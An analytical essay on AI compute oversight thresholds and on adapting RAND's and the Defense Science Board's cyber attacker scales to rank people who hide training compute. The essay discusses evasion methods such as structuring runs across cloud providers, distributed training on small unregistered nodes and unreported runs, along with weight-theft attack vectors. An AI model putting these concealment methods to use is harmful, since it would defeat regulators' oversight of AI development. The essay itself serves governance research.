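# Applying Cyber Attacker Tiers to the Evasion of AI Compute Oversight

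## AI compute oversight and what counts as evading it

AI compute oversight governs AI through rules and checks based on processing power. Whether an organisation must report to a regulator, register equipment or admit inspectors depends on how much compute is behind its model or how many specialised chips it holds. The European Union and California have such rules in force, the US federal government had one from 2023 to 2025, and researchers have drafted treaties that would apply similar rules to countries. These rules work only if the overseer knows that the compute exists, so a developer or government that wants to escape them has a reason to hide its compute.

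### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Developers make a modern AI model by training it: computers work through a large body of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the standard estimate for language models,

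C = 6ND,

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights and a reported total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by this formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

A FLOP total measures the size of the job, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. Specialists often express that speed in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

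Regulators worry about what a model can do, and most would rather measure that directly. Scher and colleagues would also have preferred a limit on capability, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it exists. Developers do plan how much compute a training run will use. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the recitals of the EU's AI Act, which say that because training takes considerable planning, a developer should know before a model is finished that it will cross the compute threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that training needs power-hungry facilities, which an overseer can detect, and that governments can deny people access to advanced chips. Neither is true of algorithms, which anyone can copy.

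Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability level that took 10^25 FLOP to reach would take roughly 4 × 10^23 three years later, and a threshold left at 10^25 would miss it.

### Why large clusters have seemed easy to find

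Frontier developers have usually trained on thousands of chips in one place, because the chips must exchange data constantly and short, fast links are the simplest way to do that. The buildings that house these chips are conspicuous. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimates that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use.

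Smaller sites can also be detected, down to a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, which would need an unusually large cooling plant for its floor area. They report that a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. This is one open-source analysis, as they acknowledge, and none of the operators in the sample were trying to hide their sites.

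Overseers can also monitor compute through the chip supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines for the most advanced production. An overseer with access to these companies could count new chips as they leave the factory.

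### The thresholds and their status in December 2026

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text as consolidated on 27 July 2026). The developer must then, among other duties, carry out safety evaluations, mitigate risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

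Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, which it can do by delegated act, without a new law. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

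California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than that amount, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. If the developer's corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains.

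Federal politicians have since tried to block such laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025), but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws on model development. States, meanwhile, have moved toward more regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, counts New York and Illinois alongside California as states with frontier-AI oversight laws. On 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed strengthening California's law with mandatory third-party oversight and an emergency power to shut systems down (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches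 California AI rules as US template*, 2026).

From October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP if they trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required cloud companies to report clusters with fast internal networking that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is on the order of 100,000 H100s.

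The strictest scheme in the table below is a draft treaty that has not been adopted. Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor any training above 10^22 FLOP that was not banned. Several existing models, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, already exceed the limit on training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty is lacking. Other proposals would set much higher limits, such as the cap of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

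The draft treaty would also require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. This hardware limit backs up the training limit by making an illegal run on one unregistered cluster too slow to be worth attempting. The times below assume that chips run at half their rated 16-bit speed.

| Rule | Training threshold | Status | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
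|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Proposal | 2.3 days | 4 years |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | 23 days | 40 years |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force | 234 days | 400 years |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked | 234 days | 400 years |

The two laws in force contain no such register of hardware. They regulate developers and rely on what developers disclose. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on disclosure in this way, and that none has an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is right or that a developer has declared every run. Someone evading the European or Californian rules would need to hide a run or its true size, and under the draft treaty they would also need to hide the chips.

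### Avoidance, non-reporting, export breaches and treaty breaches

Evasion, in the strict sense, means deliberately hiding compute or training that a rule forbids or requires someone to disclose. Discussions of evasion often group together conduct that differs in legal status and motive.

Lawful avoidance involves no such hiding. A company that plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below the European presumption breaks no rule and could disclose its plan publicly. A developer above the threshold can also openly contest its classification, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Careful planning has limits, however. California adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that a model may fall under the EU Act even if its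 developer never releases it.

Failure to report breaches a duty to disclose, and it can happen by mistake. Suppose a Californian developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on an initial run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. If its lawyers count only the initial run, they will wrongly conclude that no transparency report is due. The omission becomes evasion when somebody at the company knows the true total and conceals it.

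Export controls govern where hardware goes, regardless of how it is used. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A trader who buys restricted chips for a declared customer in a third country and then forwards them to China without a licence has breached those controls, even if nobody trains a model on the chips. The Chinese buyer may have broken no domestic law and may have no training run to declare. Smuggling can supply chips to someone evading compute oversight, but a smuggled chip is not by itself evidence of a hidden training run.

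A state breaches a treaty when it does what it promised other states not to do. No treaty limiting compute is in force, but a hypothetical breach would be a government that signs the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues and then funds a secret laboratory to train a model above 10^24 FLOP. They list covert state projects like this among the ways the agreement could fail. A government could also break the limit openly, and the other parties would then have to decide how to respond, without needing to detect the breach first. A country that never signed would not be bound by the treaty, however large its training runs.

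These distinctions affect how hard an overseer should expect an evader to try. California mostly asks for documents, and Rahman gives its maximum penalty as $1 million, so a company would usually find it cheaper to disclose a run than to disguise one. Under a ban, a company would have more reason to disguise a run, because disclosing it would mean giving up the model. A state behind a secret laboratory could also use its intelligence service and its control of its territory to hide the laboratory.

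### Large runs without large buildings

Distributed training, in which one organisation trains a single model on computers at several sites, weakens the assumption that a large training run needs a single large facility. Each site, or node, trains a copy of the model on a different share of the data. At intervals, the nodes exchange their updates and average them to keep the copies aligned. Conventional methods exchange updates so often that they need the links found inside a data centre, typically 400 gigabits per second or more. Newer methods let each node train for many steps between exchanges and compress the updates it sends. Rahman estimates that these methods need, in theory, less than 100 megabits per second, which is within the range of household broadband. Kryś and colleagues note that the nodes synchronised only once every 38 minutes during the training of INTELLECT-1, a model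 trained on volunteers' and companies' chips on different continents.

Most training across multiple sites is not an attempt to hide. OpenAI and Google have trained frontier models across several data centres, and Kryś and colleagues expect more companies to do this because it is difficult to get enough electricity at one site. They reserve the word "decentralised" for projects in which many parties contribute chips and nobody is in charge. However, the same methods would also suit someone who wanted to keep each site small to avoid oversight. A node of 16 H100s draws about 16 kilowatts, if power scales down evenly from Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for a large site. That is too little for satellite imagery to distinguish the site from an ordinary commercial building.

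The draft treaty has already been revised for this reason. Its original definition of a cluster covered chips that work together over a network, so it already prohibited distributed runs on unregistered nodes. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that an inspector who found one small node might be unable to show that it was part of anything larger. The revised definition therefore also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, which forces an evader to spread the work over more sites. Rahman's simulations suggest that runs above all the thresholds in the table are feasible, at extra cost, on nodes too small to require registration under the original compute limit. However, the largest published run using this family of methods reached only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Spreading a run out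 also generally increases the number of chips that someone has to buy for it.

Compute structuring means splitting a training run into pieces that each stay under a threshold. The term echoes the banking offence of breaking up a cash deposit to keep each part below the reporting limit. In the version Kryś and colleagues describe, an actor divides a run among several cloud providers, each of which sees only a modest customer. Providers that do not share information cannot add up the pieces. The legal total is still the same when the work is split, because the EU counts cumulative compute and the draft treaty treats networked chips as one cluster.

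An overseer therefore faces possible evaders as different as a start-up that splits its cloud bill, a large company with data centres in several countries and a government with a secret programme. Checks strong enough to catch the government would be far too expensive to apply to every start-up, but those designed for start-ups would do little to stop the government. Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. Cyber security has had finer scales for years, including the research organisation RAND's five operational capacity levels and the six tiers of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Both rank attackers on computer systems. The question is whether a similar scale can also rank people who hide computers, using compute, money and concealment as its measures.

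## How RAND and the Defense Science Board rank cyber attackers

RAND built its scale to help AI developers protect model weights from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) noted that several developers had promised stronger security for more capable models, and often described that security by naming the attackers it should withstand. They had not yet specified the measures this would require, so two companies could promise to keep out the same kind of attacker but plan very different defences. RAND therefore ranked attackers first, then worked out what it would take to stop each rank.

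### The five operational capacity levels

RAND defines each level by describing a team: how many people it has, what they know, how long they work, how much they can spend, and what infrastructure and access they have before they start. An operation belongs to the level if it is roughly as capable as that team's work, or less capable. The team is only a benchmark, so two people with unusually good tools could run an operation comparable to that of ten professionals. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged and extends the framework from weights to research know-how. The table summarizes the definitions.

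| Level | People | Time | Budget ceiling | Existing infrastructure | Existing access | Example actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None | None | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority attacks |
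| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less expertise | Several months | $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major cyberattack infrastructure (outsiders) | None for outsiders; significant for insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, experienced in cyber security, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
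| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, in a similar range of fields, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State-level, built up over decades | Access built up over decades, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

From OC2 upwards, the headcount rises tenfold at each step, while the budget rises 100-fold, then tenfold, then 100-fold. An OC4 team has $10 million for 100 people, or $100,000 each for a year's work. If that has to cover their pay, little is left for anything else. Apart from its size, the OC4 team's main advantages over the OC3 team are things it does not have to buy, such as legal cover and the state's ability to intercept communications.

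Each budget also covers only one operation and leaves out what the attacker spent earlier to become capable of it. Security specialists often judge an attack by its price, such as $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit that lets an outsider run code through the Chrome browser. RAND warns that this is misleading when the attacker is a state, because states develop such tools once and use them many times, so the next operation costs them much less than the total. A government with $10 million and no history of this work could not reach OC4 with that money alone.

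### One scale for many kinds of operation

The levels classify operations, so the same attacker can run operations at several levels. An experienced hacker who sends a crude attack to thousands of addresses is running an OC1 operation. A capable criminal group is running an OC2 operation when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable, and an OC3 operation when it commits ten people to attacking one company for months. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of their operations reach OC5. RAND treats the names of the levels only as illustrations and follows the definition when a name and a definition disagree.

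RAND defines its scale as monotonic, meaning that each level includes every capacity of the levels below it, and does not present this as a finding about real attackers. The researchers acknowledge that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and prior access, and that they combined these into one ranking to allow rough comparison. A wealthy attacker with little skill, for example, does not fit neatly into any level. In such cases, the researchers advise picking the level that fits best, then adjusting the defences wherever the expected attacker differs from the definition.

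The boundaries between levels are thresholds along a continuum, not natural gaps. Suppose a gang of 30 people spends $3 million over eight months on one target. It is stronger than the team that defines OC3 and weaker than the one that defines OC4. Because each definition describes the strongest operation in its level, the gang's operation falls under OC4, even though no state backs it. A company that prepares for everything in OC4 will be over-prepared for this gang.

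### From feasibility scores to security levels

To find out what attackers at each level can do, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six information security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published sources, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with guns. RAND included most of them because it found that someone had used them in a real attack. It included a few because several experts described attacks that are not public, or because a majority thought a new method would probably work.

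The experts rated the feasibility of each vector for each operational capacity level, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers then circulated provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of a single number. The published scores are therefore the researchers' judgement of where opinion centred rather than arithmetical averages.

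Each score estimates the likelihood that a single operation could carry out the attack, which depends on whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. The experts were to imagine that the target was an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. If the attack consisted of defeating a particular defence, they assumed the company had it. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further steps.

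These scores compare attackers against the same weak target, so a company with stronger security cannot use them to estimate its own risk. They also don't account for repeated attempts. If one operation has a one-in-five chance of success, ten independent attempts have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. This omission is serious when the attacker is a state that can mount a hundred operations a year.

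RAND uses the scores to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5, where SL1 should stop OC1 operations, SL2 should stop OC2 operations, and so on. For each vector, the researchers found the lowest operational capacity level with a score above 1 and put the countermeasures in the matching security level. For example, if a vector scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, its countermeasures would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably infeasible up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The researchers then revised each level's countermeasures with the experts, partly so that the failure of one control would not expose the weights.

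The packages are cumulative. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication. SL2 adds guarded data centres and logs of all sensitive activity. SL3 requires a programme against insider threats and two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, and isolated storage with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and a completely isolated network.

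RAND makes weaker claims about how well the higher security levels protect against the matching attacker tier. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable and expected developers to need help from the national security community to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn the level into detailed requirements and argues that work must start now if SL5 is to remain possible by 2028 or 2029.

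Because words like "likely" are imprecise, two auditors could agree exactly on what an OC2 attacker is and still disagree on whether a company has reached SL2. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' safety policies, gives only partial credit to a developer that promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", because the attacker at that level is defined in numbers but nobody has specified how probable it must be that the defence holds.

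The experts agreed much more about what was feasible for weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) than for stronger ones (OC4 and OC5). Some thought the SL3 package would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about physical intrusion, supply chains and human sources. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on public cases will tend to be too low. The upper levels are defined as precisely as the lower ones, but much less evidence supports them.

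### Why crime syndicates and insiders share a level

OC3 includes both a syndicate of ten professionals with $1 million and a single disgruntled employee. They differ greatly on most of the measures in the table. The employee has far less money and expertise, and probably no attack infrastructure, but may already have permission to use the systems that the syndicate would spend months trying to enter.

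RAND puts insiders in the same tier as some outside attackers because robust defense against either takes a comparable level of investment. The defenses only partly overlap. Limiting how many people can access the weights helps against both, since an outsider may pose as an employee or take over an employee's device, but other measures mainly address one or the other. SL3 includes both sets of measures, so a company at that level pays for both.

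The attacker's resources therefore do not fully determine the level. At least at OC3, the ranking depends on how much it costs to defend against the attacker. RAND treats an insider as equivalent to a syndicate with $1 million and ten experts because defending against either costs about the same. An insider's access can reasonably be counted as a resource held in place of money, but that does not explain why it should be worth about as much as the syndicate's money and experts.

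A ranking based on the cost of stopping attackers can change when defences change. If developers found a cheap and reliable way to let staff use model weights but not copy them, insiders would become much less expensive to stop than syndicates. The reason for grouping them would then disappear, although the insiders themselves would be no different. Similarly, if a scale of people who hide compute followed the cost of detection, a new satellite or a better chip registry could move an evader down a level.

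The grouping also weakens the claim that the scale is monotonic. No single actor in OC3 has every capability the level includes, because the syndicate lacks inside access and the insider lacks the syndicate's skills. The feasibility scores handle this by using, for each vector, whichever actor in the class is best at it, so the OC3 scores describe a composite of insider and criminal syndicate. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, while warning that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company at SL2 may therefore be safe from most opportunistic hackers but still have its weights stolen by an employee.

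### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

The older scale comes from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The Pentagon had asked for ways to make its systems more resilient to cyber attack and to measure progress, and a task force studied the question for 18 months. The scale has three classes of two tiers each. Attackers in Tiers I and II use known vulnerabilities, those in Tiers III and IV find new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI create vulnerabilities in systems that may otherwise be well protected.

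| Tier | What the attacker does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| I | Relies on others for malicious code, delivery and strategy | Phishing email from an unknown sender |
| II | Develops its own tools from publicly known vulnerabilities | Email that appears to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | Discovers and uses unknown malicious code, often to steal data for sale | Software hidden deep in an operating system |
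| IV | Works in organised, well-funded criminal or state teams to find new vulnerabilities | The Flame virus |
| V | Influences commercial products during design, manufacture or supply (states only) | Modified hardware that lies dormant until triggered |
| VI | Combines cyber methods with all of a state's military and intelligence capabilities, at scale | Project Gunman |

The Soviet operation that Americans called Project Gunman shows what creating a vulnerability involves. Sixteen IBM typewriters containing a doctored metal bar reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. The bar looked like the original part but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Soviets could insert it because the machines passed through their customs checkpoints. American officials learned of the operation only from another country's intelligence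 service. Even then, about 25 National Security Agency engineers worked six days a week for months, using X-rays, to find the modification.

The Defense Science Board noted that higher-tier attackers use the simplest method that works, partly to keep their best techniques secret and partly to blend in with ordinary attacks. An investigator who finds a Tier I method therefore cannot conclude that a Tier I attacker used it. States may also employ criminal groups or other outsiders as proxies, which gives a middle-tier organisation access to higher-tier capabilities. The Board noted that this blurs the distinctions between its tiers, especially in countries where the state and business are not clearly separated.

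Scale is one of the main differences between Tier V and Tier VI. With enough time, an attacker using Tier VI methods could probably penetrate almost any target, but each such operation is slow and expensive. A Tier VI state has the money, people and equipment to run many at once. Scale also separates Tier IV from Tier III, since Tier IV teams are larger and better organised. The three classes differ in the attacker's relation to vulnerabilities, while the tiers within each of the upper two classes differ largely in the size of the organisation.

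According to the Defense Science Board, Pentagon red teams, which play the enemy in exercises, invariably got into military networks with Tier I and II methods. The teams were small, had little time and used tools anyone could download. They typically disrupted the other side so badly that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the cyber attack. Because strong attackers prefer simple methods, weak defences make it hard to tell how strong an attacker is. A Tier VI state facing these networks would have had little reason to reveal what it could do.

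The Defense Science Board recommended a different response for each pair of tiers. Well-executed defence can stop Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, an organisation must guard against known vulnerabilities and also prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The task force judged that no defence could fully stop Tiers V and VI, so the United States would also have to deter them, in the most extreme case by threatening nuclear retaliation. It thought deterrence could work because only a few states operated at this level, they had much to lose, and the United States was confident it could identify who was behind an attack on that scale. It did not expect deterrence to work on terrorists or lone attackers.

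Deterrence would need some forces that could survive a top-tier attack, but protecting every force to that standard would cost too much. The task force suggested isolating only what the most critical missions required, for instance 20 designated aircraft from a fleet of hundreds. In a 2016 follow-up, the Defense Science Board again said that defending every system equally against the most advanced threats was unaffordable and unnecessary. It also found that most Pentagon systems still lacked adequate protection, despite ample evidence that routine maintenance, such as prompt patching, would deflect the vast majority of attacks.

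### Comparing the two scales

The two scales roughly agree at the extremes. Both put an amateur with downloaded tools at the bottom and a great power pursuing its most important target at the top. In between, they can place the same attacker differently, because RAND ranks sets of resources while the Defense Science Board mainly ranks what an attacker can do to a system.

RAND and the Defense Science Board use dollar figures to measure different things. RAND's figures are upper limits on the budget of a single operation, while the Defense Science Board's are the nominal investment an attacker needs to enter each tier. At Tiers V and VI, attackers can invest billions of dollars and years of work. A state could therefore spend several billion dollars to become a Tier VI power and then carry out an $8 million operation, which would be OC4 by cost. Anyone who treated the two sets of figures as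 comparable would badly misjudge the state.

The Defense Science Board's tiers describe what an attacker is able to do, so a Tier VI state remains Tier VI even when it sends a simple phishing email. Under RAND's approach, the same state's operations can fall at different levels, depending on the resources it commits. This helps a defender who wants to know how hard a particular attack will be to stop, but is less useful to one who has to guess in advance how much a state will care.

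The two rankings also treat human sources differently. The Defense Science Board associates spies, bribery and blackmail with Tier VI, as tools of a state. It has no obvious tier for a disgruntled employee who acts alone and needs no software vulnerability, a case that RAND includes at OC3. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5, at least for stealing research know-how. If they are right, the use of human sources is weak evidence of a high-tier attacker, although running a network of professional spies may still be good evidence.

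Some schemes avoid a single ranking. STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats, records an attacker's type and role separately from its sophistication, which has seven grades from "none" to "strategic". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes six separate attributes for describing who might misuse an openly released AI model. Such profiles can describe a wealthy attacker with little skill, who fits badly into RAND's levels. But a company cannot determine from the profiles alone which of two attackers to prepare for first. RAND accepted the loss of detail so that it could match levels of attack with levels of defence.

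The Defense Science Board's tiers have a more obvious gap than RAND's levels when used to rank people who hide compute. The tiers mainly rank attackers by what they do with vulnerabilities in someone else's computers, and an organisation that secretly trains a model on its own chips may never touch anyone else's. RAND's criteria of people, time, money and infrastructure can describe almost any covert project, but its amounts are based on stealing a file, which needs skilled labour and not much equipment. The whole OC3 budget of $1 million would buy about 32 H100s at 2025 prices, before paying for electricity or staff.

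## What carries over when a threat scale is moved to a new problem

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich et al., July 2026) keeps the five operational capacity levels from RAND's earlier framework but changes the attacker's target from model weights to algorithmic insights. These are techniques or design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them cheaper to train. The paper is a useful precedent for applying the same levels to people who hide compute, though the two cases differ in important ways.

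### RAND's transfer from model weights to know-how

A developer can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most large language models. It was one of the most valuable ideas in the field, and someone could have leaked it in a conversation at a party.

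To find out how attackers might obtain such knowledge, RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts in AI research, safety, hardware and software security. Ten attended and ten contributed remotely in their own time. Beforehand, the experts assessed the attacker levels and five draft packages of defences. The researchers then held follow-up interviews, searched the literature for cases of stolen intellectual property and asked participants to correct a draft. They also calculated "gap scores" by comparing how capable the experts thought attackers were with how well they thought the defences worked. They used these scores to find packages that were too weak or too strong.

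The experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether each attack was feasible, and RAND pooled these and converted them to a five-point scale. In the 2024 study of model weights, the experts scored attacks from 1 to 5 themselves. Pooled yes-or-no answers mostly reflect how many experts think an attack would work, rather than how likely they think it is to work. An attack that nearly every expert considers barely feasible could outscore one that half of them consider certain to succeed. A score of 4 may mean different things in the two studies.

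RAND kept the attacker levels but had to rebuild much of the rest of the framework. The new list has 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier study. Six are new: drawing insights out of people in conversation, risks from former employees, surveillance from outside the organisation, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights. The first five work because people can see, remember and talk about an insight.

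RAND also wrote five security levels for insights, in addition to its levels for weights. A developer could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought attackers were more interested in the weights. The insight levels rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means limiting each person and system to the information they need. The lowest two levels resemble ordinary good practice, but the highest two may require shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would change how a company works.

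The experts judged several attacks feasible at every level, including OC1. These include using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking employees and tampering with the open-source software that developers rely on. Such attacks need little skill because they succeed mainly when the defender's staff or procedures fail. The experts thought tampering with hardware before delivery would be much harder at OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. Knowing the attacker's level therefore helps a defender predict hardware tampering, but not the use of passwords left in public code.

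Compute oversight has a similar weakness where regulators rely on disclosure. If nobody can independently check a developer's report, the developer can leave out a training run without any technical skill. A regulator would gain little from ranking evaders by capability until it could check their reports.

### Hiding compute compared with stealing information

RAND's experience suggests that a scale of attackers can be reused for a new target if the attackers still have to do the same kind of thing. Someone stealing an insight and someone stealing weights both have to get past a developer's defences, and they can use many of the same methods. Yet even this modest change required new attack vectors and new security levels. Moving the scale to compute oversight is a larger change, because an evader is hiding something of their own.

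Evading compute oversight reverses the roles in RAND's framework. The evader has a secret to protect, so it looks more like the AI developer, while the overseer trying to discover that secret looks more like the attacker. RAND's security levels might therefore be more useful than its attacker levels for understanding concealment. They describe the burdens of keeping a secret, and an evader that limited what each employee knew would have slower research and more difficult collaboration, just as a developer would. The experts at RAND's workshop considered human sources the most serious threat to insights, which suggests that an evader would also have much to fear from its own staff.

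The comparison is imperfect, however, because a leading AI developer's existence and general activities are publicly known, so it only has to protect the details. An evader may have to hide the existence of a building, its power supply and the purchase of its chips. Inspectors may also have a legal right to enter, which spies do not have.

Time also affects theft and evasion differently, because a thief can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, while an evader has to stay hidden for the whole operation. If an overseer has a 5% chance of discovering a hidden site each month, and the months are independent, the site has only about a 29% chance of lasting two years. In RAND's scale, the ability to spend years on an operation is a sign of great capability, but an evader that needs years may have too few chips.

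The evader's resources also limit what the operation can achieve. A thief who obtains the weights of a frontier model can use it immediately, however little the theft cost, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training method is only valuable to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to apply it, although a thief without these could still sell it. RAND could leave this out of its levels because the developer wants to prevent the theft regardless of what the thief does next. An overseer has to consider the evader's resources because they limit the size of the hidden training run, which is what the rules are meant to restrict.

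### Three conditions for a valid transfer

A scale for compute oversight should rank actors by how well they can hide prohibited or undeclared training, place the boundaries between levels where the overseer needs a different defence, and use observable measures.

A ranking of cyber attackers can fail when it is applied to evading compute oversight. A group of ten experienced hackers with $1 million matches RAND's definition of OC3, while a regional cloud company that owns 5,000 H100s and employs no hackers would be near the bottom of the scale. But the group could buy only about 32 H100s, which would take two years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The company could reach it in under five days. Both times assume that the chips run at half their rated speed.

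The company may still not be the more successful evader, because an overseer might already know about its chips. A sensible ranking would need to consider both the size of the run and the chance of completing it undetected. One test would be to estimate, for each level, the largest run that an actor could finish with no more than a 10% chance of discovery. If that run were smaller at a higher level than at a lower one, the levels would be in the wrong order. RAND had less need for such a test when it moved from weights to insights, because actors who are good at stealing one kind of information from a company are usually good at stealing another.

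A boundary between levels is useful if an overseer would act differently on either side of it. Koopmanschap and Barten's satellite classifier worked only above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. Sites with 20,000 and 50,000 H100s are both well above this, so putting them in different levels would not change how an overseer looked for them. A boundary near 10,000 H100s per site would be more useful, because the overseer would have to rely more on chip records or informants below it. RAND's boundary between OC1 and OC2, at a budget of $1,000, makes sense for hacking but not for compute, because neither level's budget is enough to buy a single H100.

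Observability is harder to achieve. In work on cyber threats for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Mateski, Trevino and colleagues note that organisations find threats easier to list than to describe, and easier to describe than to measure. An overseer with the right access could compare a company's chip holdings with sales records and its electricity use with its bills, but could not measure its skill at concealment in the same way. Known cases of evasion would understate that skill, just as public cases of state hacking understate the skill of state hackers.

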